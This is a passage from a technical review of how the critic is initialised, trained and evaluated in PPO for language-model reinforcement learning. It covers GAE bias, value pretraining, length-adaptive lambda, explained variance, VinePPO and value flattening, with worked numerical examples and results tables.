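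### Whether an arbitrary value function adds bias

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), an influential paper on critics, seems to contradict this account. Yuan, Yue and colleagues proposed training the critic and the policy with different values of $\lambda$. They argued that this is safe because PPO can use any value function without making the policy gradient more biased.

Their proof rewrites the GAE advantage as a weighted average of returns minus the prediction at the current prefix. For the second token in the example, it is

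$$\hat{A}_2 = (1-\lambda)\times0.3 \;+\; (1-\lambda)\lambda\times0.8 \;+\; \lambda^2\times1 \;-\; 0.6$$

The proof then drops the last term, 0.6, because it is a baseline. This step is valid because any number that depends only on the prefix could replace 0.6 without changing the expected update. But the critic also predicted the 0.3 and the 0.8, which remain in the expression. Replacing the 0.3 with the correct 0.7 raises the advantage only when the policy picks this token, so it changes the expected update, from −0.05 to +0.05 when $\lambda = 0$.

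The statement is therefore true of the baseline that PPO subtracts, but not of the predictions it bootstraps from. It holds for an arbitrary value function only when $\lambda = 1$, because the bootstrapped terms then have no weight. Schulman and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2015. A weaker version of the claim is defensible, namely that using different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy does not in itself cause bias, and that an accurate critic is safe to bootstrap from however it was trained.

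The method can still work despite the flaw in the proof. Yuan and colleagues trained the critic in advance and found that, on mathematics problems, policies trained with $\lambda$ slightly below 1 did better than those trained with $\lambda = 1$. The reduction in noise probably outweighed the added bias. Venkatraman and colleagues instead set $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic, accepting more noise so that the critic's mistakes cannot bias the policy.

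## How the critic is initialised and trained

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors bias the policy. The critic therefore needs to be roughly accurate before the policy starts learning from it, and to stay accurate as the policy changes. Developers must choose its starting parameters, training targets and output range, and the responses it learns from. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from tasks with verifiable rewards and may not carry over to RLHF.

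### Copying the reward model

A reward model is a convenient starting point for the critic because both have the same kind of last layer. Lambert describes copying the reward model as the standard that InstructGPT set. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports the same choice even when automatic checks supplied the reward. A common alternative is to start from the supervised model and add a last layer with random weights.

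A reward model is trained only on its output at the last token of a finished response, so training does not constrain its outputs at earlier tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, lists these outputs for one short response. The first is −4.87, most of the others lie between −4 and −7, and the last three are −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. Only the final 0.65 is a real score. The outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative across the policies and reward models tested. A critic initialised with the reward model's parameters therefore starts by predicting a very low score for nearly every unfinished response.

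Yuan and colleagues found that initialising the critic as a copy of the reward model made PPO fail on long mathematical reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As soon as training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The reward did not depend on length, so the researchers examined the advantages and found that the earliest tokens had the highest ones. The copied critic's prediction rises as a response looks more complete. Each rise is a positive temporal-difference error, and GAE gives a token credit for the rises that follow it.

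Advantages computed from the critic's predictions include a bootstrap error, which does not cancel because it differs between possible next tokens. Suppose the critic predicts −3 from a half-finished solution. If the policy writes an answer, the response looks nearly complete and the prediction rises to −1. If the policy starts checking its work, the prediction stays at −3. With $\lambda = 0$, answering gets an advantage of +2 and checking gets 0, even when checking would make a right answer more likely, so the policy learns to stop early.

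The same starting point seems to have done little harm in early RLHF. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* even credits it with better initial policy updates. The summaries in that work had at most 53 tokens, so with $\lambda = 0.95$ the observed reward still had a weight of about 7% in the first token's advantage. In a response of several thousand tokens, that weight is practically zero.

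### Value pretraining

To fix the problem, Yuan and colleagues trained the critic before the policy, a step they call *value pretraining*. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the observed rewards until its loss levelled off. The loss fell quickly at first, as the predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly, as the critic learned which prefixes tend to lead to right answers. They then started PPO from the saved critic, and responses no longer collapsed in length.

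Pretraining the critic, together with a change to $\lambda$ described below, raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, according to the paper's summary, but these two figures come from runs with different length limits. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6, PPO with both changes 41.9 and GRPO 35.8. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, PPO with both changes scored about 49 and GRPO 38.9. After 100 steps of PPO, policies whose critics had been pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps scored 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1, respectively. The researchers suspect that the critic with the longest pretraining overfitted, though a five-point difference on one competition is weak evidence of that.

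They did not report a run that kept the change to $\lambda$ but left out pretraining. An overlapping team at ByteDance later did, in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The team combined seven changes to PPO, scored 60 on AIME 2024 with a model of the same size, and then removed the changes one at a time.

| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |
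| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| $\lambda$ that adapts to length | 45 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| All seven (ordinary PPO) | 5 |

Removing value pretraining brought back the collapse and lowered the score by 49 points. The drops from removing each of the seven changes separately add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55 points that all the changes gained together. The changes therefore depend on one another, and the 49-point drop overstates what pretraining would add to ordinary PPO.

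*T1* (2026), a report on an agent for command-line tasks, shows how poorly a critic can predict outcomes without pretraining. The policy and the critic had 122 billion parameters each. Without pretraining, the critic's explained variance started at −33.6, so the variance of its errors was about 35 times the variance of the outcomes it was predicting. Explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In another run, the critic first trained for one pass over a set of tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also differed in their tasks and rewards, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

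Much of the critic's initial error comes from its new last layer, and *S3AC* (2026) reports that smaller starting weights there cut the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Starting the predictions in a sensible range can be enough. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps, with returns between 0 and 1. With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. Training the critic for 30 steps first prevented this. Setting the last layer to predict 0.1 everywhere also prevented it, and let the policy start learning at once. Long reasoning may need more than a sensible range, since Yuan and colleagues' policies did better after 100 steps of critic pretraining than after 50.

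Pretraining the critic is not always necessary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, started their critics from base models with a random last layer and still trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter policies stably. They set $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, so the critic's early mistakes added noise to the policy update but no bias. They also averaged over 8,192 responses per iteration, which would have limited the noise, and updated the critic 12 times for each policy update, which would have helped it catch up quickly.

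### Separate lambdas for the critic and the policy

A pretrained critic still has to be updated as the policy changes, and the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 makes this difficult for long responses. The observed reward has a weight of $\lambda^n$ in the critic's target for a prefix $n$ tokens before the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 0.60 at 10 tokens, about 0.006 at 100 and $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000.

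Yuan and colleagues describe this as a decay of the reward signal. The weight lost by the reward goes to the critic's own predictions at later positions in the response, so the target does not shrink towards zero. For an early prefix, the target consists almost entirely of the critic's previous outputs. Information about the outcome spreads backwards by roughly 20 tokens with each batch, so it would take about 500 batches to cross a 10,000-token response, and the policy would change many times during those batches.

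*Decoupled GAE* uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, so every target is an observed reward, and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. The critic's targets are noisy, but it can average out the noise over many responses, while the lower $\lambda$ makes the policy's advantages less noisy. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, policies trained with a $\lambda$ of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 scored 34.3, 41.3, 41.9 and 29.4 on AIME, respectively.

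Yuan and colleagues also report a score of 29.4 without decoupled GAE. Three of the four scores for that run match those for a policy $\lambda$ of 1, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it shows the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy but does not test the effect of bootstrapped critic targets. The score of 33 in the VAPO table seems to test that effect, because the researchers attribute the drop to 33 to the fading reward.

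*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* shows that using the same outcome as the target at every token has a drawback, because it penalises differences between the critic's predictions within a response.

### Adapting lambda to response length

A fixed policy $\lambda$ treats short and long responses very differently. The weights that GAE gives to successive temporal-difference errors add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which gives a rough count of how many tokens ahead the advantage looks. With $\lambda = 0.95$ the count is 20 tokens, a fifth of a 100-token response but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. Yue and colleagues set it to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length $L$:

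$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weight of the outcome in the first token's advantage is then about $(1 - 1/(\alpha L))^L \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length.

| Response length | $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.9975 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.99975 |
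| Outcome's weight for the first token | about $2\times10^{-9}$ | about 0.08 |

VAPO used $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes the outcome's weight for the first token constant but negligible. The gain of 15 points must therefore have come from the longer horizon, which was about 5% of the response instead of 20 tokens. The policy still got nearly all its information about early tokens from the critic's predictions, which fits with its collapse when the critic had no pretraining. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* also recommends length-adaptive GAE, but its small test used $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the outcome some direct influence at every token.

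Researchers disagree about whether the policy's $\lambda$ should be below 1. *Start Classifying* reports the best results with $\lambda = 1$, but Yuan and colleagues scored about 12 points lower with that setting. The best choice probably depends on how accurate the critic is and how many responses each update averages over.

### The range of predictions and the scale of advantages

Most of these experiments changed several things at once. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee) instead changed a standard recipe one step at a time. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematical problems that the model could already solve. Any sound recipe should have brought the reward close to 100%, so a failure would point to the training method rather than the model's ability. The paper also tracked AIME 2025 scores to check whether the policy was overfitting.

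Ordinary PPO collapsed even with $\lambda = 1$. PPO limits the probability ratio, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. The researchers first changed the clip to limit the change in probability itself, and training became stable. It became unstable again when they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, and they kept this setting as a stress test for the next changes.

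The next change was to the critic's output. A reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot average 1.4 or −0.3, but an ordinary last layer can predict either. The researchers passed its output $z$ through a function that keeps the prediction between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arctan z\right)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes a prediction of 0.5, an output of 1 becomes 0.75 and an output of 10 becomes 0.97. This mapping removed the extreme predictions, and the training reward approached 1.

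The researchers then trained the critic on observed rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, as in decoupled GAE, while keeping $\lambda = 0.99$ for the policy. Rewards became steadier and rose faster. Before this change, the critic's explained variance had climbed to nearly 1 while policy training was still unstable. They had measured it against the bootstrapped target, in which an outcome 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004. The critic was mostly learning to reproduce its own previous outputs, which is easy whether or not they are right, so explained variance is informative only when the target is the observed outcome.

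The last of these changes removed the usual rescaling of each batch's advantages to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic predicts exactly 0.99. Successes have an advantage of 0.01 and failures −0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so rescaling makes the spread ten times larger. At a success rate of 99.99%, the factor would be a hundred. Rescaling therefore keeps updates from shrinking as the policy approaches its best performance, and it also amplifies the critic's errors. It also subtracts the batch average, which can turn a small positive advantage negative. Without rescaling, the training reward was about the same, but the AIME score held up better.

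Larger tests supported bounding the critic's predictions more strongly than leaving advantages unscaled. Qi and colleagues trained the small model on about 40,000 problems and two 30-billion-parameter models on another dataset. Their baseline already had the new clip, observed-reward targets and length-adaptive GAE. Adding bounded predictions and unscaled advantages improved AIME 2025 scores in every case. With one of the large models, the baseline stopped improving within the first 100 steps. Removing the bound from a successful run on the 40,000 problems slowed learning and lowered the final score, while restoring the rescaling made only a modest difference. Open-Reasoner-Zero had also trained stably with rescaled advantages, so rescaling is not always harmful.

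The test closest to human feedback used open-ended prompts and a language model that scored responses against rubrics. The new recipe learned faster than both the critic baseline and a method with a group baseline, although the group-baseline method eventually caught up. The bound requires a known range of rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed range, and KL penalties also enter the critic's target, so a developer using the recipe for RLHF would have to limit the rewards and the penalties or choose a wide range.

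*Start Classifying* bounds the critic's output differently. Its critic assigns probabilities to 101 values between fixed limits, and PPO uses the probability-weighted average. Each training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return instead of a single number. On five mathematics tests, this raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 15.9 to 18.7. A critic that predicted only the probability of success scored 15.5, so keeping predictions between 0 and 1 does not explain the gain by itself.

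### Responses that run out of room

Training runs limit the length of responses, and some responses reach the limit before they finish. Since a reward model's score for an unfinished response means little, the summarisation reproduction gives such responses a fixed score of −1. In work on reasoning, developers often drop unfinished responses from the policy update, so that a promising solution doesn't count as a failure just because it was cut off.

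With PPO, it seems natural to drop them from the critic's training too. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove that this changes the goal of training. For simplicity, treat a whole response to one prompt as a single action. Let $C$ be the set of completed responses and $P_\theta(C)$ the probability that the policy finishes. The average reward among completed responses is

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[R\mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)}{P_\theta(C)}$$

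Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the policy, so the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_C = \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(R(y)-J_C\big)}{P_\theta(C)} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-J_C)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\;\big|\;C\big]$$

A critic trained only on completed responses learns to predict $J_C$, the average reward among completed responses. With that critic as the baseline, the policy gradient from completed responses is exactly the gradient of $J_C$. Dropping cut-off responses from both updates therefore maximises reward *given* completion, and nothing in that objective directly rewards finishing. Suppose the policy finishes 90% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.6 on those and 0 on the rest. If it then finishes only 20% but averages 0.9 on those, $J_C$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the overall average falls from 0.54 to 0.18.

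If the critic trains on all responses, it predicts the overall average $V$, and the policy update from completed responses becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J_C + (J_C - V)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(C)$$

The second term pushes the policy to finish whenever completed responses do better than average. This push gets stronger as fewer responses finish. In the example, the term's coefficient is 0.06 when 90% of responses finish and 0.72 when 20% do. The proof assumes an accurate critic, and its result may not hold exactly when each token has its own advantage.

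Experiments by Zhou and colleagues matched the prediction. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 programming problems with graded scores. When they dropped cut-off responses from both the policy and critic updates, scores on completed responses rose, but eventually almost no responses finished. When they kept these responses in both updates, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Dropping them only from the policy update worked best, although unfinished responses still spiked near step 160.

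An external failure, such as a phone disconnecting, can also cut a rollout short. The usual approach is to use the critic's prediction in place of the missing reward. Beechey and colleagues instead assumed a future value of zero, which sped up learning and raised final success, probably because their critic's predictions were unreliable.

### Prompts with noisy rewards

Keeping cut-off responses in the critic's training makes its targets noisier, and some prompts are much noisier than others. For a critic with an ordinary linear last layer, Zhou and colleagues show that the average squared size of that layer's gradient is proportional to

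$$\big(V - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

As the critic improves, the part of the squared gradient that comes from its own error shrinks, but the part that comes from variation in the rewards does not. Suppose the critic already predicts the average reward accurately on two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one and 0.3 on the other. The noisier prompt will still produce squared gradients 36 times as large on average.

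EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which makes the two noise terms equal. The critic's best prediction for a prompt is still the average reward, because a positive weight doesn't change it. The method also sets a minimum standard deviation, because a prompt whose sampled responses all earned the same reward would otherwise get a very large weight. Estimating the standard deviation took 16 or 32 responses per prompt, so this version loses one advantage of a critic, the ability to work with a single response.

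The method also splits each batch into four critic updates. Training software usually shrinks any gradient above a set size, so one extreme response can reduce the effect of every response in the same update. Putting fewer responses in each update limits how many are affected, but makes each update noisier.

Zhou and colleagues compared EasyPPO with other methods on programming, AIME 2024 and questions that required a search engine.

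| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, cut-off responses dropped from the policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| *Start Classifying* | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| VAPO | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

The table gives each run's best score, so it doesn't show that every method except EasyPPO later collapsed on at least one task. It covers one run per method and task, but on programming the researchers repeated the two best methods with three different critic initialisations. Two of the three runs that only dropped cut-off responses from the policy update collapsed, while none of the EasyPPO runs did.

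Zhou and colleagues' PPO baseline had 30 steps of critic pretraining and $\lambda = 1$, so it was much stronger than the version that scored 5 on AIME in 2025. VAPO did worse than this baseline on two of the three tasks. This was not an exact replication, because Zhou and colleagues left out VAPO's extra imitation of correct responses and used a newer model, but VAPO's earlier advantage may depend on the setting.

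### Reading explained variance

Developers usually track the critic's progress with *explained variance*:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

It is 0 for a critic that predicts the same number everywhere, and it has no lower limit. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is a useful threshold. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values across prefixes, $E$ the variance of the critic's errors and $N$ the remaining randomness of the outcomes. Then

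$$\mathrm{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}$$

Negative explained variance means that the critic's errors vary more than the values it should predict. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the average reward would then give less noisy advantages than subtracting the critic's predictions. In a small maze game, Pan and colleagues added noise to a trained critic's predictions. The policy got worse as the noise grew and collapsed completely when the noise had pushed explained variance far below zero. Pretraining the critic for 200 steps helped on this game and on a box-pushing puzzle, as did ignoring the critic for the first 25 to 50 steps.

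Values above zero are harder to interpret, because a low value can result from unpredictable outcomes rather than a poor critic. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. At the start of each response, $S$ is 0.09 and $N$ is 0.16, so even a perfect critic has an explained variance of only 0.36. If the policy succeeded half the time on every prompt, a perfect critic's explained variance would be 0.

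Explained variance also does not change if the critic's predictions are all wrong by the same amount, such as 4 too low for every unfinished response. With $\lambda = 0.95$, however, this error adds $4\times0.95^n$ to the advantage of a token with $n$ tokens after it. The added amount is 4 for the token that ends the response and 0.02 for a token 100 places earlier, so the policy learns to stop early. Comparing the average prediction with the average reward would reveal this error.

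High explained variance can be a sign that training has failed. In Zhou and colleagues' programming runs, the explained variance of the *Start Classifying* critic approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, probably because the outcomes had become easy to predict. A critic can also reach high explained variance by distinguishing good responses from bad ones, even if its predictions barely change within each response. Such a critic gives little information about individual tokens.

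Improving the critic's explained variance does not guarantee a better policy. In *T1*'s preliminary runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, doubling the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. The developers then turned to the training data.

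## Why the critic fails to generalise

Value pretraining and observed-reward targets don't make a critic's predictions accurate on new prefixes, though they can keep the critic from ruining a training run. Nearly every prefix the policy generates is new. Researchers who compare critics' predictions with the results of many sampled continuations find that the predictions often fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones, although they can distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

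### Which labels are limited

In RLHF, human comparisons are the scarce labels, and they train only the reward model. The critic's labels are the rewards for the policy's own responses. The reward model scores these responses without human help, so a developer can get more labels for the critic by sampling more responses and paying for the computing time.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the final reward in these labels is the reward model's score. The labels therefore inherit the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, a well-trained critic will predict a high score for any prefix likely to lead to a long answer. Further sampling will not change this, because the critic is correctly predicting a flawed score.

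The critic also makes its own errors in predicting the score. Reward models fail on text unlike their training data because nobody has labelled such text. A lack of relevant training data explains the critic's errors less easily, because the critic trains on the policy's current output.

### One outcome per response

With $\lambda = 1$, a 1,000-token response gives the critic 1,000 training targets. Without KL penalties, they are all the same number because they come from a single outcome. A batch of 512 such responses contains over half a million targets but only 512 outcomes.

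A single outcome is weak evidence about an average. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, averaging the rewards of $n$ continuations estimates $p$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In ordinary training, the critic usually gets one continuation from each prefix. If a continuation succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, a value estimate based on one continuation has a standard error of 0.5. Telling a value of 0.5 from 0.6 with a standard error of 0.05 takes $0.25/0.05^2 = 100$ continuations from the same prefix, and telling 0.50 from 0.52 equally reliably takes 2,500.

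Prompts are an exception because each one is sampled repeatedly. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) sampled each mathematics problem eight times on each of eight passes through the data, which gave 64 outcomes per prompt, though from a changing policy. A critic trained this way gets a fair amount of evidence about how hard each training problem is, but very little about any particular prefix deep inside a solution.

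For those prefixes the critic has to pool outcomes from different responses, so it must recognise which of their shared features matter for success. This is difficult because the outcome doesn't identify the few steps that matter. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how much each step changed the chance of solving a problem, and found that most changed it little or not at all. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in robot control, where training on returns alone taught a critic too little about how a scene changes over time.

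### Checking a critic against 256 continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train RhoMath, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath, which has 7 billion. They used problems from two datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long and earned a reward of 1 if the answer was right and 0 otherwise. To estimate the true values, the researchers cut responses off after each reasoning step, sampled 256 continuations from the policy and averaged their rewards. The standard error of each average is at most 0.03.

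The critics did well on the usual measure, explained variance, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers calculated it against the sampled values rather than single outcomes, so randomness in the outcomes did not lower the scores, and a perfect critic would have scored close to 1.

Closer checks of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH gave worse results. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to only about 65%. The critic often gave high values to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low values to prefixes from which it nearly always did. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the step the critic valued most highly had the highest sampled value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

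A critic can combine high explained variance with near-random choices because values differ much more between problems than between alternative next steps. As an illustration, let the standard deviation of values be 0.35 between problems and 0.1 between the next steps available at one point. A critic that knows exactly how hard each problem is, and nothing about the steps, then has an explained variance of

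$$\frac{0.35^2}{0.35^2+0.1^2} \approx 0.92$$

and still picks among the five steps at random. It would be a useful baseline but no help in assigning credit within a response.

The critic's error also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorised values, while later steps are more varied and require it to generalise. Another of their results fits this hypothesis. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, PPO did not learn faster, and at the highest setting it diverged.

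The growing error may have another cause. The true value is usually close to 0 or 1 near the end of a solution, so a critic whose predictions stay near the middle will be further off there even if it has memorised nothing. Tests on unfamiliar problems don't settle which explanation is right. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic's squared error doubled on one new dataset but fell slightly on two others.

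### Replacing the critic with sampled continuations

A language model can continue from any prefix as often as needed, whereas a robot usually cannot return to an earlier moment and try again. VinePPO uses this ability to replace the critic. After each reasoning step, it samples $K$ continuations from the current policy and takes their average reward as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The extra continuations are used only to estimate values, not to update the policy directly.

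One of the published examples gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The policy tried to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$. That step received an advantage of −0.6, and later steps received 0 because the solution had already failed.

This is the $\lambda = 0$ advantage without the bias from a critic's errors, because sampled values are right on average for any $K$. They are noisy, but less so than the reward minus a baseline. With the default $K = 9$ and values near 0.5, each sampled value has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two has a standard error of 0.24. At such a prefix, the reward minus a perfect baseline has a standard deviation of 0.5, so an equally precise estimate would take about 4.5 times as many responses. The PPO runs in this comparison used $\lambda = 1$, so their critic's errors made the updates noisier without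 biasing them. VinePPO therefore probably outperformed PPO mostly because of lower noise.

VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models and both datasets, and the gap was wider on the harder MATH problems. Between 70% and 90% of its value estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. It also picked the best of five next steps with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough in value to distinguish them. The estimates became more accurate later in the response, because sampling noise shrinks as the value approaches 0 or 1.

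| On MATH | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per PPO step | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per VinePPO step | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply a saving closer to twofold than threefold. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 raised accuracy and reduced the total time needed, because the better updates outweighed the slower steps. Removing the critic also freed the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer occupy.

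Sampling continuations takes much more compute as responses get longer. Continuations from evenly spaced steps are on average half as long as the full response, so nine continuations from each of ten steps contain about 45 times as many tokens as the response itself. If the response is ten times as long and its steps stay the same size, the continuations contain about 450 times as many tokens as the response. For responses of tens of thousands of tokens, a working critic would need far less compute.

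### Value flattening

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* examines critics on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and reports a failure it calls *value flattening*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, then sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in each of 64 responses. The values estimated from these continuations often rose or fell sharply between points, while the critic's predictions barely moved. The run already used observed rewards as targets and pretrained the critic on 20 batches, so those two repairs do not prevent flattening. As training went on, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

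The researchers trace this partly to the squared error. For a response with $T$ predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$, average $\bar v$ and reward $R$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any difference between them. In the earlier four-token example, the predictions were 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 and the reward was 1. Their average is 0.55, so the loss is $0.2025 + 0.0325 = 0.235$. Predicting 0.55 everywhere would reduce the loss to 0.2025, even if the second token was a mistake that the policy later repaired.

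This penalty cannot be the whole explanation. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in an appendix that, with unlimited data, the best prediction for each prefix is still its true value. A low prediction after a mistake raises the loss if the response recovers, but lowers it if the response fails, which happens more often. The critic can only learn this by comparing many responses that contain similar mistakes. If there are few such responses, or the network does not represent their mistakes as similar, flat predictions are the safer fit.

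The critic also fails to generalise because neighbouring prefixes produce almost the same update. The gradient for the critic's last layer at position $t$ is $2(v_t-R)\,h_t$, where $h_t$ is the hidden state. Prefixes that differ by one token have very similar hidden states, and their predictions are usually all too low or all too high, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. The researchers found that this similarity stayed high throughout training and fell as the distance between tokens increased. A thousand targets from one response therefore act much like one target repeated, moving all the predictions up or down together.

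The researchers also tested flattening outside language, using FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from it, and the researchers could compare the critic's predictions with the true values. As they enlarged the grid while keeping the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. A larger grid under fixed settings probably also means fewer visits to each square, so the test doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of scarce data, though the two occur together in text.

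The damage from a flat critic depends on $\lambda$. For example, a problem might start with a value of 0.5 and reach 0.95 after a decisive step. With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that keeps predicting 0.5 gives every later token an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, although little remains to be decided. The average squared advantage is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for an accurate critic, so the updates for those tokens are about five times as noisy, though still correct on average.

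With $\lambda = 0.95$, the problem is worse. If the critic predicts the same value at every token, the temporal-difference error is zero everywhere except at the last token, where the reward arrives. GAE passes almost none of that final error back to a token 100 places earlier, so the policy learns almost entirely from the end of the response.

### Supervising three prefixes

The proposed repair, SP3O, applies the critic's loss at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. Responses of 6,144 tokens or more get a fourth at 95%. The critic still makes a prediction at every token, and the rest of PPO stays the same. SP3O reduced the error in the critic's value profile, measured after subtracting each response's average, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions.

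| Average accuracy (%) | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

The gain over PPO was 8 points on mathematics for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger one. Supervising four or eight prefixes worked nearly as well as three, while 16 or 64 gave results close to those of ordinary PPO. The extra prefix near the end of long responses also helped. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy was 44.1%, and a measure of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

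The placement results don't fit the proposed explanation well. Training the critic on prefixes at 20%, 50% and 80% of the response gave 44.7%, but training it on three random prefixes gave 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random prefixes are usually far apart too, so their gradients should not be especially redundant. Their average squared error equals, in expectation, the average over the whole response, so random placement trains the critic towards much the same objective as ordinary PPO, with more noise. A similar result is therefore unsurprising. The benefit seems to come from where the supervised prefixes are, but it remains unclear why the fixed positions work so well.

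### Adding up changes in value

Wang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind SP3O, tested whether a critic's predictions rise when a solution improves and fall when it gets worse. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and saved five versions. From each version they took 512 responses and estimated the value at nine points along each response, using 128 continuations per point. They then measured how often the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighbouring points. Agreement was 50.3% in the first version and 45.9% in the last, somewhat worse than chance. Many of the true changes are small, and sampling noise can reverse their apparent direction, which pulls any critic's agreement towards 50%. But counting only changes larger than their standard error barely helped in a related test with a frozen policy, where an ordinary critic agreed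 51.2% of the time.

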